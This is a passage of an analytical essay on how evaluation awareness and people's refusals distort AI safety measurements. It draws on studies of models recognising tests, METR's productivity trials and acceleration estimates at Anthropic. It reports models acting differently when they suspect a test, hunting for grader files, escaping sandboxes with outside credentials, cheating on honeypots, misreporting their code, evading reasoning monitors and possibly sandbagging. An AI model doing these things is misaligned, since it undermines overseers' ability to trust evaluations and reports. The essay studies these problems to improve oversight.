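| 15% | 0.55 | 7.9% | −7.2 points |
| 17.5% | 0.725 | 6.3% | −11.2 points |
| 20% | 0.90 | 3.8% | −16.2 points |

Because of this foldover, an alarm set at 8% would sound for the two safest models but not for the three most dangerous, and an alarm set at 10% would never sound. A small rise Δp in the true rate adds (1 − a)Δp to the reading, while a small rise Δa in recognition subtracts (p − q)Δa. The reading falls when the second amount exceeds the first, which becomes more likely as p and a increase.

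Testers who know a can still calculate an upper bound on the true rate without knowing q. Since q cannot be negative, m is at least (1 − a)p, so p is at most m/(1 − a). With 20% recognition, the true rate is at most 1.25 times the measured rate. With 90% recognition, it could be up to ten times the measured rate, or 38% for the most dangerous model in the table. The bound holds only if testers detect every case of recognition and if the recognised runs would otherwise have had the same rate as the rest. The second condition fails if the model recognises the most tempting scenarios most easily.

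Models also sometimes suspect a test during ordinary use. If they do so in a share d of real cases, the true rate becomes (1 − d)p + dq, and the bias becomes (a − d)(q − p). The bias therefore depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during ordinary use.

### Does recognition increase with capability?

A 2025 study of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, found that recognition of tests increased with model size according to a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplied the measure by the same factor. The study used linear probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a test or an ordinary request. A successful probe shows that the model contains this information, but not that the model acts on it.

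*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Recognition of tests in the models' writing rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. During tests, some models searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might contain the scoring program.

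Developers' reports from 2026 continue the trend. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The commentator thezvi quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and concludes that, without a change of course, future versions will always recognise tests. The increase between these two models fits the trend but is weak evidence for "always".

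Some models from outside the United States can also recognise safety tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, gives a plausible reason for the trend. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from software tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The share of tests that models recognise therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so testers can influence it.

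*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to act against its instructions. In most scenarios, the models' outputs almost never mentioned being tested. Recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding details were. Removing instructions to reflect on its thinking eliminated recognition even in capable models. A test with a different prompt might therefore have shown a weaker trend, and rates from different developers' tests are not comparable.

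### Spoken and unspoken recognition

Testers often measure spoken recognition by counting the runs in which a model mentions a possible test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. A model can also recognise a test without writing about it, and researchers then have to infer the recognition from its internal activity.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions the test can be almost useless as a correction if the model often recognises tests without saying so. Suppose the model that misbehaves 20% of the time in ordinary use and recognises 90% of its tests mentions the test in only a third of the runs where it recognises one. A tester who discards those runs keeps 70% of the total. In 60% of the total, the model silently recognises the test and misbehaves 2% of the time. In the other 10%, it doesn't recognise the test and misbehaves 20% of the time. The average misbehaviour rate in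 the kept runs is (0.6 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%)/0.7, or 4.6%, which is only slightly closer to the true 20% than the uncorrected 3.8%.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to monitor it. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.2 recognised tests, as reported in the system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of recognition, 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the recognition isn't connected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means that the recognition is connected to a concrete choice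 or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

The 43% excludes tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised without this affecting any of its choices, because those score lower. This may make the figure more useful for estimating the bias, since recognition that changes nothing adds no error. But cheema rightly objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. Anthropic has estimated something close to a in the formula but not q − p, which is needed to tell whether the measured misbehaviour rates are too low or too high.

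The ceiling on the true rate is still useful for some results. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If the true rate were still 21% and better recognition explained the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 85% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/21) and behave perfectly in all of them.

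That is about twice the 43% in Anthropic's audits. The sandbox scenarios differ from the audits, and the judge may have missed some cases, so recognition could be higher in the sandbox. But at least part of the improvement is probably real.

### Models that did worse in the test than in real use

A study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 found that models behave worse when they recognise a test, whereas the usual fear is that they behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined AI agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide how to respond. They compared the agents' decisions in a safety test with similar decisions in production (real use).

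The production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether agents respect warnings. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test alone would have made every model look more dangerous than it was.

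The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Success varied with what a model thought the test was about, not with whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1%. The rate was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% in runs where it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection.

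Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. Developers train agents to ignore such instructions. A genuine warning in a file can look much the same, because it is also text from someone other than the user telling the agent what to do. An agent that believes it is facing an injection test may try to pass by ignoring the warning. This counts as a failure, although the same agent might have respected the warning in a real project. That would explain why the bias made models look less safe, when people had feared it would make them look safer. That fear depends on models knowing which behaviour the tester wants, and these models often guessed wrong.

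These success rates show only an association. Some scenarios could be both harder to handle and easier to mistake for an injection test, in which case their difficulty, rather than the wrong guesses, could explain the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that changed what the agent was told about the test. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate substantially.

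The experiment is the strongest evidence in the study because the agents faced the same test each time and only the description changed. It shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour, but not how much of the gap between the test and real use comes from those beliefs.

Causes other than recognition probably contribute to the largest gap, which was 37.4 points. If recognition alone produced it, the gap would equal (a − d)(q − p). Going by spoken recognition, a − d was at most 83.7% − 4.6%, or about 79 points, so recognised runs would have to fail at least 47 points more often than unrecognised ones. Even the difference between right and wrong guesses was only 38.5 points.

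A model may behave differently in a test and in real use because the two situations differ, not because it recognises the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can be convinced it is in a real situation and still act differently once deployed, because the test didn't reproduce the conditions that matter. Infobae notes that Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to production cases only approximately. If the test cases were harder, models would do worse on them even without recognising them as tests. The sample of six models is also small.

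Despite the gap, the test was useful for comparing models, because those with higher test scores also tended to do better in production, OpenAI reports. But the gap varied by 27 points between models, so adding the same number of points to every score would not correct it. A model that scores 50% with a gap of 10 points succeeds 60% of the time in production, while one that scores 40% with a gap of 37 points succeeds 77% of the time.

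### The sign of the bias can change

A test that overstates danger today may understate it later, if models become better at guessing its purpose. Let c be the share of recognised runs in which the model guesses correctly. The misbehaviour rate in recognised runs is then a mixture,

q = c·q_right + (1 − c)·q_wrong.

The failure rates in OpenAI's study were 38.7% after a correct guess and 77.2% after a guess that the test was about prompt injection. Suppose a model's failure rate without recognition were 50%, and that every recognised run fell into one of these two groups. With half the guesses correct, q would be about 58%, and the test would overstate the danger. With 90% correct, q would be about 43%, and the test would understate it. The error changes sign when c reaches about 71%. The 50% is invented, but q would fall as c rises whatever that rate was.

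*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that behaviour depended on what the model thought a test was for, this time in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The study sorted runs by the model's written reasoning. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Two tests that a model recognises equally often could therefore produce quite different errors.

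Hobbhahn's account fits the original fear. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's recognition that it was being tested, and decreased when they added it. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's study, because Apollo tests for covert misconduct, and a model that recognises such a test can probably guess fairly easily what the tester wants to see.

A model that recognises a capability test could also underperform on purpose, which would make the capability estimate too low.

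### One added line and Fable 5.2

An informal experiment shortly after the release of Fable 5.2 appeared to show the feared effect, that a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that lets testers see whether a model cheats. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

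Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent about an evaluation had no significant effect. The honeypot result may differ because the line in the honeypot also stated that the test measured behaviour, which comes close to telling a model that the testers are looking for cheating. On that reading, the result resembles the condition in which OpenAI's agents learned the correct purpose. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so the difference may have another cause.

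Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, 23 points less than Fable 5.1. The bias formula gives the share of these runs in which Fable 5.2 would have to silently recognise the honeypot to explain the whole difference. Suppose both models would cheat in 57% of runs if they never recognised the honeypot, and that Fable 5.2 always recognised it with the line present, so that q is 7%. The share is then (57 − 34)/(57 − 7), or 46%. Nobody has measured the actual share, and a real improvement would produce the same 34%.

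Other observations in the post make it less likely that the improvement is complete. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In some runs that the automatic graders flagged, the model had misreported the numbers its code used, in ways that changed what the solution did. These cases had looked like false positives until they were checked more closely. The model also exploited flaws in a programming task that nobody had built as a honeypot. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

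The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The work took a couple of days and tested a single added line, unlike anything a model would normally encounter, in one honeypot. peralice calls the result "very tentative". The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice became less sure of that description of the model's general attitude after a comment by another user, Tim Hua, and changed the title. The post still reports the measured drop from 34% to 7%.

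### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to reduce the problem. Testers can make test environments more like real use, developers can keep information about tests out of training data, and researchers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

OpenAI has taken realistic testing furthest with deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Testers take a random sample of users' real conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased candidate model write the next reply. AI graders then count how often the new replies contain each type of misbehaviour. Because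 nearly everything in the conversation is real, the candidate should suspect a test about as often as it would in ordinary use. In the formula, a is close to d, so the bias is small whatever the difference between q and p.

Recognition rates in the simulations were similar to those in real traffic and much lower than in traditional tests. Testers can also compare the method's forecast with the true value, which most AI safety tests don't allow. Once the model is released, the same graders examine its real conversations, so testers can calibrate the method by measuring how far off the forecast was.

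The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the forecasting system after the model's release. It also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models. Across all three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were usually within a factor of two to five of each other.

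Two comparisons show how useful that is:

- OpenAI's traditional tests use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, little better than a coin toss. Deployment simulation was right in 12 of 13.
- A much simpler forecast assumes that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

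A safety monitor is most valuable when something has changed, so the second result is less damaging than it looks.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An alarm set to trigger at a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would not have gone off. Williams and colleagues traced the biggest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as software tools that responded differently than in real use. They tested this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users were asking. If the environment had been reproduced perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

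Realistic tools are hardest to provide for agents, which may use them hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI uses a separate language model to imitate the tools' replies, but warns that inconsistencies in them can reveal that the environment is artificial. Replay therefore disguises a test best in plain conversation, where an AI model can do the least direct harm. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series left out Codex and business traffic.

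Testing on old conversations is also likely to miss rare disasters. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions risks that appear in only one out of tens of millions of conversations. Even if OpenAI had used all 1.3 million conversations to test one model, a failure that occurs once in ten million would have had only about a 12% chance of appearing. Old conversations also can't contain situations that arise only when people give a more capable model new powers. The comparison with reality covers ordinary use, so the calibration range may again not extend to dangerous cases.

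Finally, agreement between forecast and outcome is no evidence about misbehaviour that the graders can't detect, because the same graders produce both numbers and would miss it in each.

### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Researchers can also try to stop the model from recognising a test, rather than making the test more realistic. They look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that is stronger when the model processes tests than when it processes ordinary requests, then weaken that pattern while the model takes the test. If this reduced a to zero without any side effects, the measured rate would equal p. The difference between that rate and the rate in normal runs would then be the bias, which cheema wants Anthropic to report.

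In 2025 Anthropic suppressed a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that distinguished tests from conversations. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, while misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures warrant caution, but their direction agrees with Hobbhahn's account that removing a model's recognition of tests makes covert misbehaviour more common.

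The model may have recognised some tests without saying so. Suppose the true rate p were 9%, the top of the range, and the 80% included every case of recognition. The model would then have misbehaved in 9% of the other 20% of normal runs, giving an overall rate of at least 1.8%. At that rate, 100 runs would produce no cases about one time in six, so the reported 0% could be luck, but in several hundred runs it almost certainly wouldn't be. If it wasn't luck, either the model silently recognised some of the other 20%, or suppression changed more than recognition.

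The side effects of weakening a pattern associated with tests are hard to rule out, because the pattern may have other functions. The Longterm Wiki lists a feature for "fake or suspicious content" among those that grew stronger in Sonnet 4.5 during training. Weakening such a feature could make a model less alert to fraud as well as to tests, and it might then misbehave more for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. Researchers can check for general damage by weakening a random pattern by the same amount. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the increase doesn't come from lost recognition, but the check can't rule out harm specific to the chosen pattern.

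Testers may also fail to see that suppression is incomplete, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. In that case, the drop in mentions overstates how well suppression worked. If different beliefs about a test have opposite effects, as they did for OpenAI's agents, weakening one belief more than another could raise or lower the measured misbehaviour rate. A higher misbehaviour rate under suppression is a good reason to distrust the result without suppression, but it isn't yet a reliable measurement of what the model would do in real use.

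## Measuring how much AI speeds up work when people will not work without it

People, like AI models, can change their behaviour in ways that distort a safety measurement. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up the work of building better AI by comparing people working with and without AI, but those who gain most have the most reason to refuse to work without it. As AI becomes more useful, more of them may refuse, and the measured speed-up can fall while the true speed-up rises.

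### Why the speed of AI research is a warning sign

AI models that speed up AI research help produce stronger models, which may speed up the research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research and development (R&D) compresses many years of progress into months. Safety work would then have much less time to keep up. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between yearly reviews. If research goes twice as fast and the ability doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold.

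The true value here is the factor by which AI speeds up the work, and underestimating it delays the alarm. A factor of 2 means that researchers achieve in one year what would take them two without AI.

### How METR's trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers assign each task at random to be done with or without AI. Hard tasks are equally likely to be in either group, so apart from random error, any difference in average time is due to AI.

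METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers (METR, 2025). It began a larger trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. Developers described each task they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. In February 2026, METR explained why the second trial's results were unreliable (METR, 2026).

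| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The speed-up factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so 18% less time is a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22. Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects online posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity gain.

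### Why the measured speed-up is probably too low

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to join the trial. Randomisation cannot correct for either choice, because both come before METR assigns the tasks.

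Withholding a few tasks can make the measured speed-up much lower than the real one. Suppose the returning developers withheld one task in ten, and AI would have made those tasks ten times faster. Their average speed-up across all tasks would then be 1.22^0.9 × 10^0.1, or about 1.5 instead of 1.22. Nobody knows what share of tasks developers really withheld, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any.

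Some developers also did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the recorded times without AI would be too short, which would again make the speed-up look smaller. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken.

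METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025. Calling the estimate a lower bound assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would help with most. Their judgment was wrong in the first trial, when they believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down. But withholding tasks biases the result even if developers are only roughly right about which tasks gain more than others, and that is much easier to judge than the exact gain.

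METR also expects the distortion to grow as AI improves and developers expect more from it. The mechanism is plausible, and developers did become more reluctant to work without AI between the two trials. But METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 over the same period, and lower pay gives people less reason to put up with slow work. METR judges from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that pay contributed. Because both changed between the trials, comparing the trials cannot show how much each mattered. Randomly assigning developers to different pay rates would help to separate the two effects.

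### A trial in which the reading falls

Suppose a developer's work consists of two equally large groups of tasks, and AI speeds up the first by a factor of 1.2 and the second by a factor of 3. The geometric mean suits ratios because a task that takes half as long and one that takes twice as long average out to no change. For two equal groups, it is the square root of the product of the two factors, so the true average speed-up is √(1.2 × 3), or about 1.90.

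If the developer withholds a share w of the second group, the trial contains one part of the first group to every 1 − w parts of the second. With speed-ups s₁ and s₂, the measured average is

m = (s₁ × s₂^(1−w))^(1/(2−w)).

If the developer withholds half of the second group of tasks, the measured average speed-up is 1.63. If a better AI model then raises the second group's speed-up to 6, and the developer withholds 80% of those tasks, the true average rises to 2.68 but the measured average falls to 1.57.

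| Speed-ups in the two groups | Share of second group withheld | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 3 | none | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1.2 and 3 | 50% | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| 1.2 and 6 | 50% | 2.68 | 2.05 |
| 1.2 and 6 | 80% | 2.68 | 1.57 |
| 1.2 and 6 | 100% | 2.68 | 1.20 |

If the developer had continued to withhold only half, the reading would have risen to 2.05. The reading therefore falls as the true speed-up rises only if withholding increases fast enough to outweigh the real gain. An alarm set at 2 would not go off at either 1.63 or 1.57, although the true speed-up had passed 2.

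Researchers could partly correct this by asking developers to log the tasks they withhold. In the example, the submitted tasks from the second group still show a speed-up of 3 or 6, so weighting that group to include its withheld tasks recovers the true average. The method works only if the submitted tasks resemble the withheld ones. It becomes less precise as developers submit fewer tasks from the group, and it fails if they submit none.

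### Asking people how much faster they are

A survey avoids refusals because nobody has to give up AI, but METR's first trial showed how unreliable the answers can be.

Anthropic's staff have given much larger estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026 they estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

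Suppose AI speeds up tasks that make up 40% of a research project and leaves the other 60%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. A sixfold speed-up on the 40% makes the whole project 1/(0.6 + 0.4/6), or 1.5, times as fast. A twelvefold speed-up makes it 1.58 times as fast. The speed-up that staff honestly report for their tasks could therefore double while the pace of research rose by only about 5%.

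The wording of the question matters too. Anthropic had earlier put the gain in its staff's productivity at four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines such a gain as one where the company would be equally well off if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's author thought a gain that large was very unlikely by this definition.

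METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR still runs its own surveys. In one from May 2026, it asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since AI may lead people to do more of the work it makes easy, whether or not it is worth much. METR calls surveys flawed but useful alongside other evidence.

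Counting output has a similar weakness, because more lines of code do not necessarily mean more useful code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

### Fixed tasks

Researchers can stop people from withholding tasks by assigning the same tasks to everyone, some with AI and some without. If the tasks in the worked example were a fair sample of both groups, this design would correctly measure 1.90 and then 2.68.

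Choosing a fair sample is difficult because AI changes what people work on. Developers told METR that they have shifted toward tasks that suit AI agents, so a set of tasks that represented their work in 2024 might leave out much of what they do in 2026. People could also still refuse to take part, though METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which should reduce refusals. It is also considering having each person use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would prevent some of the selective submission of tasks, but METR expects more people to refuse, and comparing people instead of tasks requires a larger sample to detect the same effect.

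A controlled comparison of AI researchers working with and without AI would be harder to organise than one of open-source programmers, though The Decoder reports that METR thinks it would be extremely informative. A company that stopped its researchers from using AI for a month would also lose part of a month's progress, and that loss grows with the speed-up the company hopes to measure.

Testing the AI model alone on fixed tasks avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but like other capability tests, it stops measuring improvement once models score near the maximum. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate.

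### An index in which Claude rates its own contribution

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is based on the company's actual research, so nobody has to work without AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

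A model that rates its own contribution might credit itself with human work, but the low February figure limits how much of the rise this could explain. If the rate of false credit was constant, it must have been below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced a higher February figure. That is far too little to produce 26%. The rate could have risen since February, for instance if a newer model did the rating, or if researchers delegated so much of the writing that the records no longer showed whose idea an experiment was. Having people rate a random sample of the same work, without seeing Claude's verdicts, would test for this.

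Even a perfect rating would measure Claude's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If Claude led 26% of the work, measured by the time people would need for it, and did it instantly while the rest went at its old pace, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other 74% would speed up research further, but the index does not count it. The index also cannot rise above 100%, even though research could continue to speed up after that point.

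The index may still be a useful early sign of a move from assistance to automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

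In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to work out why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not try those models itself.

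The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

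The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

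A one-time jump could also look like faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, and the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The exercise was informal and used only a handful of points, but it suggests that a jump may explain part of the increase but not all of it.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance. For example, Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found on three capability measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

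"Twice the earlier pace" is also different from "twice as fast as without AI". If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The real factor may be somewhat higher, because the earlier pace already included some help from AI.

### What METR's approach avoids and what it adds

METR's main estimate compares the company with its own past, so it does not require volunteers to give up AI or depend on how productive people feel. It also includes unreleased models. Infobae reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate that excluded the newest of these was 1.7.

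Anything else that changed after October 2025 can distort the result. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Hiring is another possible cause of the acceleration, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate progress in research as a whole. Its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which would hide part of any further acceleration.

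The study also depended on Anthropic for its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot check how METR weighed that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

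Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk is real, and it makes independent checking hardest where AI speeds up work most, because a company has the most to hide from rivals when it has found something that works. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

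METR's access revealed information missing from the public record. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, yet the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" made the threshold sound safely out of reach.

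In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

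## Calibrating in the dangerous range and setting the alarm with an allowance

When an estimate falls just short of a limit, as Anthropic's figure of just under 2 did, somebody has to decide whether its possible error is large enough to act on. Nuclear engineers make that decision before an instrument goes into service. They work out how wrong the instrument could be at the limit and set the alarm threshold that much lower. This allows for a curved response as well as random error, but only if someone has measured the curve in the dangerous range.

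### Correcting the reading

The other way to deal with a curved response is to correct it by working backwards from each reading to the true value, as Lanza and Stagi did for rain gauges. The slope of the curve determines how much this magnifies random error. A small change δx in the true value changes the reading by about f′(x)·δx, where f′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. Working backwards means dividing by the slope, so an error σ in the reading becomes an error of about

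σ/f′(x)

in the true value. The example curve, f(x) = x/(1 + x/200), has a slope of 1/(1 + x/200)². A random error of 3 units in the reading therefore becomes about 7 units at a true value of 100, 48 at 600 and 300 at 1,800.

At the high end even this formula understates the error, because the curve bends noticeably within the range of the random error. When the true value is 1,800, the average reading is 180. A reading of 177 converts to 1,539 and a reading of 183 to 2,153, so the upward errors are larger than the downward ones. If the random error has a standard deviation of 3, the average of many corrected readings is almost 50 too high. Averaging the readings before correcting them removes nearly all of this bias, provided the true value is steady. Random error can also push a single reading to 200 or more, which doesn't correspond to any true value.

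An error in the curve itself is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose the instrument ages so that its readings level off at 190 instead of 200, and nobody updates the correction. At a true value of 100, the corrected reading is 97, which hardly matters, but at 1,800 it is about 1,220, a third too low.

An alarm can use the raw reading. The example curve rises throughout, so the corrected reading passes the limit of 100 at the same moment the raw reading passes f(100), which is 66.7. The alarm needs only that number from the curve, though correcting the display helps people judge how bad things are.

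### From the limit to the threshold

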